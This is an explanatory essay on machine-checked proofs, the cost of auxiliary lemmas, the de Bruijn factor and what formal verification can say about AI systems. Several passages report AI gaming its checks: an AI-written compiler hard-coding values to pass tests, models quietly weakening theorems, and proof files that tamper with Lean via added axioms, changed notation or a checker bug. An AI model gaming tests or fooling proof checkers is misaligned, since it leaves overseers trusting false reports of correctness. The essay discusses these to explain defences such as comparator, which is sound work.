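# Auxiliary lemmas and the cost of formally verifying claims about AI systems

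## What a machine-checked proof is, and which claims about AI it can address

A machine-checked proof, or formal proof, is written in a language precise enough for a computer program to check every step. People write these proofs in software called proof assistants. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces proof assistants back to Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. The main ones today are Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Mathematicians use them to settle whether a long argument is right. Engineers use them to show that a program behaves properly on every input, including ones nobody thought to test. The two software projects with the best records are seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C.

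Formal proofs tend to be very long, even when the claim is short. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, which takes one line to state in Lean. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, completed the first formal proof of the theorem after eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote that one line and no other mathematics. Claude wrote 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs, and about 13 million lines of code. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform Claude used, counts that as more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

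Nearly all of those lines exist only because the first line depends on them, and a person or a program had to find, state and prove each piece. How much work does it take to verify a claim, and who or what does it? For decades skilled people did this work, which took years of their working lives. AI agents now write many of the proofs, which considerably changes the effort required. This also makes the question more important, because some of the claims that people most want to verify are about AI.

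### How a proof assistant checks a proof

The user starts with a specification, the formal statement of what the proof has to establish. Slides by Lean's developers contain an example small enough to follow in full. It concerns this program, which reads a number into b and then shuffles it about:

```
input b
a := b
a := a + a
a := a - b
```

The specification is that whatever number the program reads, a ends up holding that number and the computer's memory stays as it was.

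The person writing the proof types a command, Lean displays what is left to prove, and the person types the next command. Here the first commands deal with reading the number. Since it could be any number, the proof calls it v. The remaining goal is a claim about the last three instructions, starting from a state in which b holds v. After the first of these, a also holds v. After the second, a holds v + v, and after the third it holds v + v − v, which Lean simplifies to v. It remains to prove that v equals v and that the memory equals itself. One more command proves both, and Lean reports that no goals are left. The proof covers every number the machine can represent, whereas testing would cover only the numbers tried.

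Lean turns the commands into a complete proof with every inference spelled out and passes it to the proof checker, which accepts or rejects it. Lean is a large piece of software, but the checker is small. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), puts the size of such a checker at a few thousand lines. Isabelle has a similar design, in which only a limited part of the code can create a theorem (Amazon Science, *Isabelle/HOL*).

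Even this toy proof uses a lemma, a statement proved in order to prove another. By this lemma, to prove that two instructions in a row give a desired result, it is enough to show that the first leads to a state from which the second gives that result. It is an auxiliary lemma because nobody would want it for its own sake. The proof applies it four times.

Now suppose the program repeats its last two instructions a thousand times. It is simpler to prove this program correct with an invariant than by stepping through every repetition. An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every step or round of the program preserves. Here, the invariant can be "both a and b hold the number the program read", which is true before the first round and stays true after each one. The specification places no requirement on the final value of b, but the proof fails unless the invariant includes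 b.

Larger systems require refinement, a proof that every behavior in a detailed description of a system is allowed by a more abstract description. The seL4 developers proved that their C code refines an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. A certificate is data that comes with an answer and lets a simple program confirm it. For example, the numbers 7 and 13 are a certificate that 91 is not prime, because a program can multiply them and check that the result is 91.

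In interactive proving, a person or an AI agent writes the steps and the software checks them. In automatic proving, the user writes only the statement and the program "will find a proof or fail", as van Doorn (2024) puts it in *The internals of Lean*. The toy proof above is interactive. For an automatic example, Marijn Heule and colleagues put a puzzle about Pythagorean triples into pure Boolean logic (AND, OR and NOT) in 2016, and solvers helped to produce a proof of 200 terabytes. Boolean logic is simple enough for powerful solvers. The richer languages in which people state most mathematics and most claims about software have no full automation, so someone has to come up with the lemmas. Amazon Science attributes this lack of automation to the languages' expressiveness. Automation also has a theoretical limit, since Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for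 every statement, whether a proof exists.

### What the user still has to trust

A proof checker rejects a wrong step whether a professor or a language model wrote it, and a proof that an AI found by trial and error is as good as any other once it passes. This is the main reason to machine-check AI-written work.

Checking a proof is harder when its author might be trying to cheat. Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code meant to trick the user. A proof file can run its own code while Lean builds it, and that code can tamper with the system by adding an axiom (a statement Lean accepts without proof) or by changing the notation so that the theorem on the screen means something else.

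The manual recommends a tool called comparator for such cases. A trusted person writes the statement in one file, leaving a gap for the proof, and the AI submits a second file with the gap filled. Comparator builds the second file in a sandbox, confirms that the statement and all the definitions it depends on match the original, and checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it then runs the proof through several independently written checkers. The user still has to trust the logic, the sandbox, comparator itself, the statement, and that the checkers don't all share a bug. If the claim is about a program, this trusted base also includes the formal models of the programming language and the hardware.

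The checkers belong on that list because they can have bugs. A release note from Lean (2026), dated 28 July, describes one that let a malicious program make Lean's checker accept a proof of "False", or of any other theorem. The attack worked even through comparator. An outside checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had previously had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that one proof could exploit both. The developers have fixed the bug in Lean. In October, de Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean had two checkers that were themselves verified and would soon have a third.

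So bugs in checkers look like a real risk that more engineering can reduce. But no checker can determine whether a statement is the one the user meant.

### Three kinds of claim about AI

"Verifying AI" can mean verifying something an AI produced, the software that runs or confines a model, or the trained network itself. The formal statements in these three cases have very little in common.

Fermat's Last Theorem belongs with the things an AI produced. Its statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, all of which Mathlib already defines, and Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that the statement Claude proved matches Mathlib's own version. A program takes more care. In February 2026 de Moura reported that Claude had converted zlib, a compression library that countless systems use, from C into Lean, and had proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original.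 Shorn of its technicalities, the theorem is:

```
decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

The statement has to include the data (a sequence of bytes), the compression level, both functions, and the possibility of failure, which is why "ok" appears on the right-hand side. The February version also required the data to be smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), a condition nobody had asked for. Claude had picked that bound because it was enough to complete the proof. In later slides by Lean's developers, the caller sets the limit instead. The theorem does not cover how well the program compresses, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation.

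Claude appears in neither statement, so it does not matter that nobody fully understands how Claude works inside.

A machine-checked proof can address claims about the software around a model, such as claims about isolation. An AI agent may run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. A program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart. Amazon has verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of its hypervisor that enforces this separation. The claim, as Saidi puts it in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, is that no unauthorised entity can read or modify a virtual machine's private data.

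Making that formal takes a lot of work. For the secrecy half, Chong, Dockins and colleagues require, roughly, that if two situations differ only in one virtual machine's private state, an observer cannot tell them apart except through information that the specification allows out. The formal statement has to cover the state of the whole machine and every operation that a virtual machine can request. It also has to define who counts as an observer, what counts as private and which leaks are acceptable. The models and proofs come to about 330,000 lines and do not yet cover every operation. They also assume that the hardware and the compiler for Rust, the language of the code, are correct.

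The theorem holds however clever or hostile the software in the virtual machine is, because it covers everything that software could do through the verified operations. The developers of seL4 make the same argument for their kernel, which lets critical components run next to untrusted software if the system is set up correctly. But the guarantee covers only the verified operations. If the operator gives an agent an email account, a proof of isolation does not protect against what the agent sends.

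Claims about the trained network itself are the hardest to state in a useful form. The standard example is robustness. A classifier gives each image a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Take one photograph x₀, which the network puts in class c, and a small number ε:

```
for every image x:
  if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of x₀,
  then score(x, c) > score(x, i) for every class i other than c
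```

In other words, no tiny change to the photograph changes the answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which each problem consists of a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. The proving is automatic, and the tool must either prove the property or find an input that breaks it. Such an input is a certificate, which the organisers check by running the network on it.

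The network has no specification of its own, only a file of numbers, so the formal statement has to refer to that file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out what else the statement needs, including the shape of the inputs and outputs and the type of number involved. The number type matters because tools often reason about exact real numbers, while actual networks run on rounded ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about this gap between the theoretical network and the deployed one. Worse, ONNX, the usual file format, has no formal semantics, so there is no exact definition of which function a given file computes.

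All this work yields a guarantee only about images close to one photograph. People want to know whether a powerful model will do harm, and harm happens outside the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) therefore sets out an ambitious programme for safety guarantees that requires a world model (a formal description of the system's surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier. Nobody has such a world model for everyday life.

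### Why people hope proofs can help oversee AI

One reason is that reading and testing don't keep up with AI-written code. de Moura points to a C compiler of 100,000 lines that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks, and which had some values hard-coded to satisfy its tests. A capable enough system can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without being right in general, but a theorem about all inputs leaves no untested cases to exploit. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, applies the idea to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. On this view, a person checks the short statement, including its definitions and assumptions, and the proof checker checks the long proof.

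The other reason is that the models producing all this output can also write the proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, written by someone who works on a verified compiler, reports that Claude wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof in about four days. The author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. Anthropic suggests that formalisation may be the only feasible way for mathematics to keep up with AI contributions.

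One weakness of a machine-checked proof is that the statement it proves may be the wrong one. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is therefore fair for the proof itself, but too strong if it includes the specification.

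The second is the work of producing the long proof, which the division of labour takes off the human reader but doesn't eliminate. De Moura thinks this work was always the obstacle and that AI is removing it. The evidence in that February essay was mostly zlib, a sequential program with a clear written standard, and de Moura grants that a database engine or a distributed system would be harder.

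## Why a short claim needs many auxiliary lemmas

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains more than half a million lemmas for a one-line claim. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the proof of a compiler that handles only sums, which is simple enough to follow by hand. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2023) traces this example to a 1967 paper and notes that students now do it as an exercise.

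### A compiler for sums

An expression here is either a number or the sum of two smaller expressions. The compiler turns it into a program for a stack machine, a simple computer that keeps its numbers in a pile and works only at the top. The machine has two instructions. "Push n" puts the number n on top of the pile, and "add" takes the top two numbers off and puts their sum back.

```
compile (n)        =  push n
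compile (e₁ + e₂)  =  compile e₁, compile e₂, add
```

The expression 2 + (3 + 4) becomes push 2, push 3, push 4, add, add. With the top of the stack on the left, the machine goes through [2], [3, 2], [4, 3, 2], [7, 2] and [9]. The claim is that this always works:

```
for every expression e:
  run (compile e) []  =  [value e]
```

In other words, the compiled code, started on an empty stack, leaves only the value of the expression on the stack. *Library Cpdt.StackMachine*, a chapter of Adam Chlipala's textbook on Rocq, says that a pencil-and-paper proof might stop here with the words "by a routine induction". Induction on expressions means proving the claim for single numbers, then proving that if it holds for two expressions, it also holds for their sum. The assumption that it holds for the two expressions is called the induction hypothesis.

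The proof is easy for a single number, since "push n" on an empty stack leaves [n]. For a sum e₁ + e₂, the code for e₁ starts on an empty stack, so by the induction hypothesis it leaves [v₁], where v₁ is the value of e₁. The code for e₂ then starts on [v₁], but the induction hypothesis covers only what that code does on an empty stack, so the proof cannot continue.

The claim can hold for both parts of a sum and still fail for the sum, so the proof has to use something else about the compiler. Suppose the machine also had an instruction "clear" that empties the stack, and the compiler turned every number n into "clear, push n". The claim would still hold for 2 and for 3, because "clear" does nothing on an empty stack. It would fail for 2 + 3, because the second "clear" would throw the 2 away.

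The repair is to prove more. Write v :: s for the stack s with v on top:

```
for every expression e and every stack s:
  run (compile e) s  =  (value e) :: s
```

Now the hypothesis for e₂ applies to any stack, including one with v₁ on it. Starting from s, the code for e₁ leaves v₁ :: s, the code for e₂ leaves v₂ :: v₁ :: s, and "add" leaves (v₁ + v₂) :: s. The original claim is the case where s is empty. A stronger statement can be easier to prove by induction because the proof can assume that statement for the parts, which gives it more to work with.

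There is a second gap. The compiled code for a sum is one long list of instructions, while the hypotheses are about pieces of it. So the proof needs a lemma about running two programs p and q in sequence:

```
run (p, then q) s  =  run q (run p s)
```

Northeastern University's *Lecture 22*, which works through the example in Lean, shows that this seemingly obvious lemma is false for the machine as the lecture first defines it. When that machine reaches an "add" with fewer than two numbers on the stack, it stops and returns an empty stack. Running "add, push 1" on an empty stack therefore gives [], but running "add" by itself and then "push 1" on the result gives [1]. The lecture fixes this by making an error a separate kind of result and adding a condition to the lemma. If p runs from s without error and leaves s′, then running p followed by q from s gives the same result as running q from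 s′. The lemma is true without this condition for Blazy's version of the machine, which skips any instruction it cannot carry out.

The lecture's proof also reveals a mistake in the compiler. The "add" instruction takes the top number first, so the machine computes v₂ + v₁ where the expression has v₁ + v₂. The order doesn't matter for addition, but a compiler that handled subtraction the same way would be wrong. The lecture fixes this by having the compiler put the second operand on the stack first.

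Proving the one requested theorem required proving two lemmas as well. In the finished Lean file, the theorem and its proof take up five lines, and the two lemmas take up 53. The file doesn't include the failed attempts, such as the first two versions of the lemma about sequences, which were both false. The first covered only empty stacks, and the second covered every stack.

*Library Cpdt.StackMachine* instead combines the two lemmas into one, which covers the compiled code for e followed by any other program, on any stack. Its proof needs a fact from the library about joining lists.

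### Other sources of lemmas

Claims that are too weak to serve as their own induction hypothesis are common in mathematics. One example is the claim that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. The first four sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16. A proof by induction would assume that the first n odd numbers add up to some square k². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and the assumption does not guarantee that k² + 2n + 1 is a square. Induction does work for the stronger claim that the sum is n², because n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

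Claims about software are often safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens however long the system runs. The usual proof uses an inductive invariant, which is a condition that remains true after any step from any state where it is true. The safety property itself is often not inductive.

For example, two programs might share a printer and a flag. A program may start printing only when the flag is down. It raises the flag when it starts and lowers it when it finishes. The two programs never print at the same time, but this property is not inductive. If the first program were printing with the flag down, the property would hold, but the second program could then start printing too. Although the system never reaches such a state, the property alone doesn't rule it out, so the proof needs an auxiliary lemma to exclude it.

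The solution is to add the property that the flag is up whenever either program is printing. The combined property is inductive, and each half depends on the other. A program can start only when the flag is down, and the new property guarantees that nobody is printing then. Lowering the flag afterwards is safe only because the original property guarantees that nobody else is still printing. The seL4 kernel has many invariants that depend on one another in a similar way.

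Other lemmas connect two representations of the same thing. The stack machine above can store numbers of any size, but real hardware stores them in words of fixed length. An 8-bit word holds values from 0 to 255, so 200 + 100 gives 44. A proof that uses ordinary arithmetic for such a machine needs a lemma that machine addition matches ordinary addition whenever the true sum is at most 255. The proof must then show that every addition in the program stays within that limit. This requires bounds on the variables, which are often invariants too.

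Compilers for realistic languages have this problem on a larger scale. In Blazy's lectures, the state of a source program consists of the values of its variables and the part of the program still to run. The machine instead has a stack and a position in the code. The proof defines a relation between the two kinds of state and shows that whenever the source program takes a step, the machine can take some steps that end in a related state. The assignment x := x + 1 is one step in the source and four instructions on the machine: load x, push 1, add, store x.

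The proof can also allow zero machine steps, because some source steps need no work from the machine. Without a further condition, though, it would accept a compiler that turns an endless loop that does nothing into a program that stops immediately. To exclude this, the proof attaches to each source state a whole number that isn't part of the correctness claim, and shows that the number falls whenever the machine takes no step. A whole number can't fall forever without going below zero, so the machine must eventually take a step.

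### What a proof without lemmas costs

Logicians have an exact version of "using a lemma", called the cut rule. The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and Γ and Δ are lists of assumptions:

```
from    Γ ⊢ A         (Γ proves the lemma A)
and     Δ, A ⊢ C      (Δ, together with A, proves the claim C)
infer   Γ, Δ ⊢ C      (Γ and Δ together prove C)
```

In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists", can do without this rule. He gave a method for rewriting any first-order proof as one with no cuts. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, an introduction to the subject by Alessandra Carbone and Stephen Semmes, notes that every formula in a cut-free proof is part of some formula in its final line, apart from the values substituted for variables. The proof therefore brings in no ideas from outside that line.

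Gentzen's theorem applies to pure first-order logic, which has no rule of induction, so it doesn't eliminate the work in the stack-machine proof. In Lean, one can remove the lemma by pasting its proof into the main proof, but the pasted text still proves the claim for every stack by induction, and somebody still has to think of that claim.

Removing lemmas from a proof, where that is possible, makes the proof longer, partly because the lemmas' proofs have to be repeated. If a proof uses a lemma twice, then without the lemma it has to contain the lemma's proof twice. If the lemma's proof in turn uses a second lemma twice, the full proof contains four copies of the second lemma's proof, and n such layers give 2ⁿ copies of the innermost proof.

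Lemmas that contain "for all" can save far more than this. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened lower bounds for cut elimination*, gives a construction that shows how. Let I(x) mean that one can get from 0 to x by repeatedly adding 1. There are two axioms about I: that I(0) is true, and that if I(x) is true then so is I(x + 1). A direct proof of I(65,536) uses the second axiom 65,536 times. Now define a new property J:

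```
J(x):  for every y, if I(y) then I(y + 2ˣ)
```

J(x) means that one can jump ahead by 2ˣ from any number one can reach. J(0) is the second axiom. If J(x) is true, then so is J(x + 1), because two jumps of 2ˣ make one jump of 2ˣ⁺¹. So J has the same two properties as I, and starting from y = 0, J(x) gives I(2ˣ). If we define K from J in the same way that we defined J from I, then K(x) gives J(2ˣ), which gives I of 2 to the power 2ˣ. Each new layer doubles the length of the formulas and adds a modest number of proof steps, but it also adds another exponential. Five layers are enough to prove I(65,536). A sixth proves I of 2 to the power 65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

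Without lemmas of this kind, a proof has to include every step. Suppose it left out the step from some number n to n + 1. Then everything the proof uses would still be true if counting stopped at n, but the conclusion would be false, so the remaining steps can't prove it.

Around 1980, Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov became the first to prove that cut elimination can make proofs grow this fast. Pudlak (1998) explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* that no tower of exponentials of fixed height can bound the growth. Buss later showed that the tower's height can come within a constant of the nesting depth of the lemmas' formulas, which is close to the worst that the known upper bounds allow. Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, quotes the logician Harvey Friedman on a version with a tower of eight 2s, in which a proof that takes about ten pages with lemmas would not fit into the solar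 system without them.

George Boolos's *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984) compares two textbook methods of proving a simple formula. The tableau method, which is closely related to cut-free proof, produces a derivation of more than 2¹²⁸ characters, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Natural deduction, which allows lemmas, can prove the formula in fewer than 3,280 characters.

The choice of language also matters, because a richer language allows stronger lemmas. In a later paper that Heck describes, Boolos found an inference whose first-order derivation needs more symbols than an exponential tower of 64 twos, even with lemmas. In second-order logic, where a statement can also begin "for every property", a person can write the derivation out, and Jeff Ketland has formalised it in Isabelle.

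Logicians built these examples to be extreme, and real proofs are usually far less extreme. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared about 143,000 proofs in Mathlib with their own cut-free forms. Of the intermediate claims inside these proofs, 74% are used exactly once, so they save no length. Naming repeated pieces could halve the size of only about 2% of the proofs. But some proofs consist of hundreds of nested cuts and would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times as large without them. Aryal also expanded the separate lemmas that each project proves for its own use, and the median Mathlib project roughly doubled in size. Aryal did not measure the effect of expanding the whole library underneath a theorem, which would be a much larger expansion.

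Lemmas can make a proof astronomically shorter, but most of the small ones inside proofs don't save any length. They probably exist because they split a problem into parts that somebody can solve and read one at a time. AI-written proofs have even more of them. In a sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, Aryal found that 40% of proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them. The figure was 13% for Mathlib, whose contributors review and polish its proofs, and 26% for human research projects.

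### Why lemmas are hard to find

Pudlak points out that cut is the only rule of its system whose premises can contain structure missing from the conclusion. This matters to anyone looking for a proof, because they start from the conclusion C and work backward to find what to prove first. With the other rules, the premises are built from pieces of the conclusion, though one may still have to choose which values to substitute. With cut, the intermediate statement A can be any statement. A proof checker can confirm that A follows from the assumptions and that C follows from A, but nothing in C indicates which A to try.

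The length of a claim does not predict how much searching its proof will require. No program can compute, for every first-order claim, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, it could also try every possible proof up to that limit and determine whether the claim has one, which Church and Turing proved impossible in general.

*Library Cpdt.StackMachine* first proves its lemma by hand, with 21 commands. It then replaces that proof with a single line that calls for induction on the expression and leaves the rest to an automatic procedure. The automation replaced nearly all of the proof, but a person still had to write the statement of the lemma.

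A failed proof also gives little help in choosing a better lemma. In the Northeastern lecture, the proof gets stuck first because the claim is too weak, then because the compiler has the operands in the wrong order, and finally because a lemma is false. Each time, Lean shows only the remaining goal, and the user has to work out what is wrong. Northeastern University advises students to stop when this happens and ask why they think the theorem is true.

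The lecture also describes the risk of wasted work when someone decides whether to prove a new lemma straight away. The lemma may not help with the main theorem, but if they assume it and finish the main theorem first, they may find that the lemma is false and that their proof is wasted too. AI agents that search for lemmas face the same risk, although they can tolerate more failed attempts.

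## The de Bruijn factor: how much longer formal proofs are than informal ones

The stack-machine proof took 58 lines of Lean, where a pencil-and-paper author might write only "by a routine induction". That comparison is extreme because the informal version leaves out nearly everything. A fairer one is between the length of a text that spells out its arguments and the length of its formal version.

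*N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath* (Dechesne and Nederpelt, 2012) describes how de Bruijn designed Automath to be relatively close to the way mathematicians usually communicate. His group could therefore translate existing books into it more or less line by line, which put them in a good position to compare the lengths of formal and informal proofs. De Bruijn reported a "loss factor" of perhaps 10 or 20 between careful ordinary mathematics and Automath. More importantly, he found that it stayed constant through a book. If it had grown from chapter to chapter, formalising anything advanced would have been hopeless.

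### Wiedijk's definition

Freek Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor* (2000), renamed the loss factor after de Bruijn and made it something one can measure. It comes in two versions:

```
apparent factor   =  size of formal file  /  size of informal file
intrinsic factor  =  the same ratio, after compressing both files
```

The informal file is the text in TeX, the format in which mathematicians typeset their papers. The files are compressed because raw file size depends on things unrelated to mathematics. The symbol ⇔ takes 15 characters in TeX and can take three in a proof assistant, and a line indented with spaces is longer than the same line indented with tabs. Compression programs store repeated strings in very little space, so long names and blank space have little effect on the compressed size.

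Wiedijk's first example is Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a 1930 textbook that builds the number system up to the complex numbers. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of it into Automath. The TeX file is 189 KB and the Automath file is 736 KB, so the apparent factor is 3.9. Compressed, the files are 42 KB and 155 KB, so the intrinsic factor is 3.7.

One short passage shows where the extra text comes from. Landau has a non-empty set N of whole numbers, and M is the set of numbers that are no larger than any member of N. To show that M doesn't contain every number, Landau needs one sentence: if y is in N, then y + 1 is not in M, because y + 1 > y. The Automath version has six steps:

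1. y + 1 > y, by an earlier theorem.
2. So y + 1 is not less than or equal to y.
3. So y + 1 fails the condition for belonging to M, at least as far as y is concerned.
4. So y + 1 is not in M.
5. This contradicts the assumption that M contains every number.
6. N has at least one member, so there is such a y.

Any reader of Landau fills in these steps without noticing. Automath had no automation at all, so Jutting had to write every one.

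Wiedijk found that formal and informal files usually compress about equally well, so the apparent and intrinsic factors are usually close. They are close for Landau, but less so for four pages from a handbook on continuous lattices, another of the examples, where the apparent factor is 6.7 and the intrinsic factor is 4.1. The figures below are all intrinsic.

The de Bruijn factor is defined only when someone has formalized an existing informal proof. Most proofs about software have no informal original, so they have no de Bruijn factor.

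### Why the answer is usually about four

Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"*, last updated in 2012, gives ten measurements for nine texts:

| Informal text | Proof assistant | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Landau, foundations of arithmetic (whole book) | Automath | 3.7 |
| Paper on the topology of digital images (one section) | Mizar | 3.1 |
| Handbook of continuous lattices (four pages) | Mizar | 4.1 |
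| Knopp, infinite series (three pages) | HOL | 3.7 |
| Engelking, general topology (one page) | HOL | 3.7 |
| Cohen, computability and logic (four pages) | HOL | 4.1 |
| Proof that an ordering of multisets is well-founded (one page) | HOL | 1.3 |
| The same page | Isabelle | 1.1 |
| Whyburn, topological analysis (one page) | HOL | 8.8 |
| Nathanson, additive number theory (one page) | HOL | 0.44 |

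Six of the ten factors lie between 3.1 and 4.1, and the usual figure of four comes from these. But the largest factor is twenty times the smallest, even though both come from single pages formalised in the same system.

According to Wiedijk, the factor depends on how much detail the original contains and how much the proof assistant does for its user. These effects can offset each other. Mizar is a higher-level language than Automath, which should lower the factor, but the paper on digital images is much sketchier than Landau's book. Several statements near its end have no proof, only a remark that they are easy to derive, so the person formalising the paper has to derive them.

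Wiedijk suggests on his web page that people generally choose texts matched in difficulty to their system, so the factor comes out around four. If that is right, the cluster reflects what people are willing to attempt as much as it reflects mathematics. Somebody who finds that each page of a book needs fifty pages of formal proof will probably pick another book, and the first one never appears in the table.

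A measurement for Lean fits the pattern, and also shows how much the factor depends on what is counted. In a 2020 discussion titled *de Bruijn factor of Lean?*, started by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, Bryan Gin-ge Chen compared a short proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a result about Boolean functions, with its Lean version. The factor was 5.12 with the comments in the Lean file included and 3.42 without them.

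### What the formal text consists of

Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, sorted the archive's lines by type. The archive is an online library of Isabelle proofs organised like a journal, and in April 2015 it had 215 articles and just over a million lines. Proofs took up 58% of the lines, definitions 8%, and the statements of lemmas, theorems and corollaries 19%. In Wiedijk's earlier count of the libraries that come with four proof assistants, proofs took up between 50% and 84%. The share is lower for CompCert, at 44%, partly because the text includes the compiler.

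The archive contained 64,497 lemmas and 17,909 definitions, or 3.6 lemmas for each definition. Dividing the line counts by the number of lemmas gives an average of three lines per statement and about nine per proof. The typical article is therefore a collection of about 300 small lemmas rather than one long argument. Even if the author wanted ten of them for their own sake, the other 290 would be there to support those ten or to be reused elsewhere.

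The odd-order theorem is a cleaner case, because the whole project had a single goal. The theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which means roughly that it can be built from commutative pieces. Its formal proof in Rocq has about 13,000 lemmas and 4,000 definitions, or 3.25 lemmas per definition. That is close to the archive's ratio, although most of the archive is computer science. Two figures are too few to establish a general rule, but the similarity has a plausible explanation. A new definition is of little use in a proof assistant until somebody has proved the defined object's basic properties, such as how it behaves under each operation that later proofs apply to it. Informal texts rarely mention these properties.

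The nine-line average does not measure difficulty. Blanchette and colleagues point out that the lines between "lemma" and "qed" show only the last stage of the work. A corollary can have a one-line proof that depends on an enormous theorem.

### Background that somebody else has formalised

The same accounting problem affects the de Bruijn factor, since lemmas already in a library don't add to the length of the formal proof. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, report a factor slightly below 1, although they consider 4 more typical and 10 not unusual. The conjecture states that if a finite family of sets contains the union of any two of its members, some element belongs to at least half of the sets. They formalised a 2021 proof by Aaronson, Ellis and Leader of the special case in which the family is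 built from translates of one fixed set in a finite commutative group.

The original proof fills one page, and the Isabelle version takes about 270 lines. About 53 of those lines prove steps that the paper leaves out, including one that counts the same elements in two different ways. The factor slightly understates how much longer the formal proof is, because the paper's file also contains a literature review and a bibliography. The factor is low mainly because Isabelle has a tool called Sledgehammer that searches for proofs automatically, and because the two formalisers had already developed the theory of sumsets (the sets of all sums a + b, with a from one set and b from another) for an earlier project. Without that theory, they would have needed far more text to formalise the same page.

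In the 2020 discussion, Buzzard worried that a formalisation might contain a lot of solid library material that no book mentions. Mario Carneiro replied that one should generally leave such material out of the count unless the informal text contains it too. This is the right rule for comparing two versions of the same content, but it makes the de Bruijn factor a poor guide to how much work formalisation takes, because somebody has to write the library.

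Gonthier and colleagues (2013) report in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* that the project took six years and had to develop libraries for finite groups, linear algebra, Galois theory and algebraic numbers. The proof of the theorem itself is about 40,000 lines, and the total with libraries is about 150,000. The de Bruijn factor therefore depends heavily on whether one counts the libraries, which make up nearly three quarters of the text.

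In 2026 AI agents formalised the theorem again, this time in Lean, working mainly from the same two books. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 626,021 lines of Lean against 40,549 lines of Rocq, a ratio of about fifteen. It gives several reasons not to infer that the Lean proof took fifteen times the work. The Rocq project could draw on a library developed in large part for this theorem, so some of what counts as project text in Lean was library text in Rocq. Rocq's proof language is also terser, and generated proofs may contain many helper lemmas that a person would have tidied away.

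Nie and colleagues didn't find a steady ratio. Across the 31 comparable sections, the Lean version ranged from 0.2 to 34.9 times the length of the Rocq version. The number of pages in the source correlated only modestly with the number of Lean lines (0.47). Two eight-page sections took 4,009 and 73,314 lines. Page count is a poor measure of how much an author assumed.

The unevenness appears within smaller projects too. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which covers mathematics used in quantum physics, algebraic arguments usually grew by a small factor. Arguments about spectra (roughly, the eigenvalues of matrices) could grow tenfold, because they needed supporting lemmas that did not exist yet. One chapter grew by an ordinary factor of 2.7, from roughly 240 lines of informal mathematics to 650 lines of Lean, but a proof of a standard theorem about matrices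 in that chapter grew from four lines to 40.

### Hours per page

Length is also a poor measure of work. Barendregt and Wiedijk (2005), in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a forty-hour week. Writing a good informal version takes about half a day. The formal version therefore takes about ten times as much work, although it is only four times as long.

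Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, worked out what such rates would mean for the whole undergraduate curriculum. The six Dutch universities that taught mathematics all covered the same twelve subjects. Wiedijk allowed one 400-page textbook for each, with 3 KB of text per page and a de Bruijn factor of four. The labour rate came from two existing efforts. A formalisation of the fundamental theorem of algebra had taken about three person-years per megabyte and Mizar's library about two, so Wiedijk used 2.5:

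```
12 × 400 pages × 3 KB × 4  =  57,600 KB of formal text
57,600 / 1,024 × 2.5       ≈  140 person-years
```

Under the forty-hour rule, the same 4,800 pages would take 4,800 weeks, or about 100 working years. The two estimates are reasonably close, though Wiedijk contributed to both. He concluded that no individual or small group should expect to build such a library alone.

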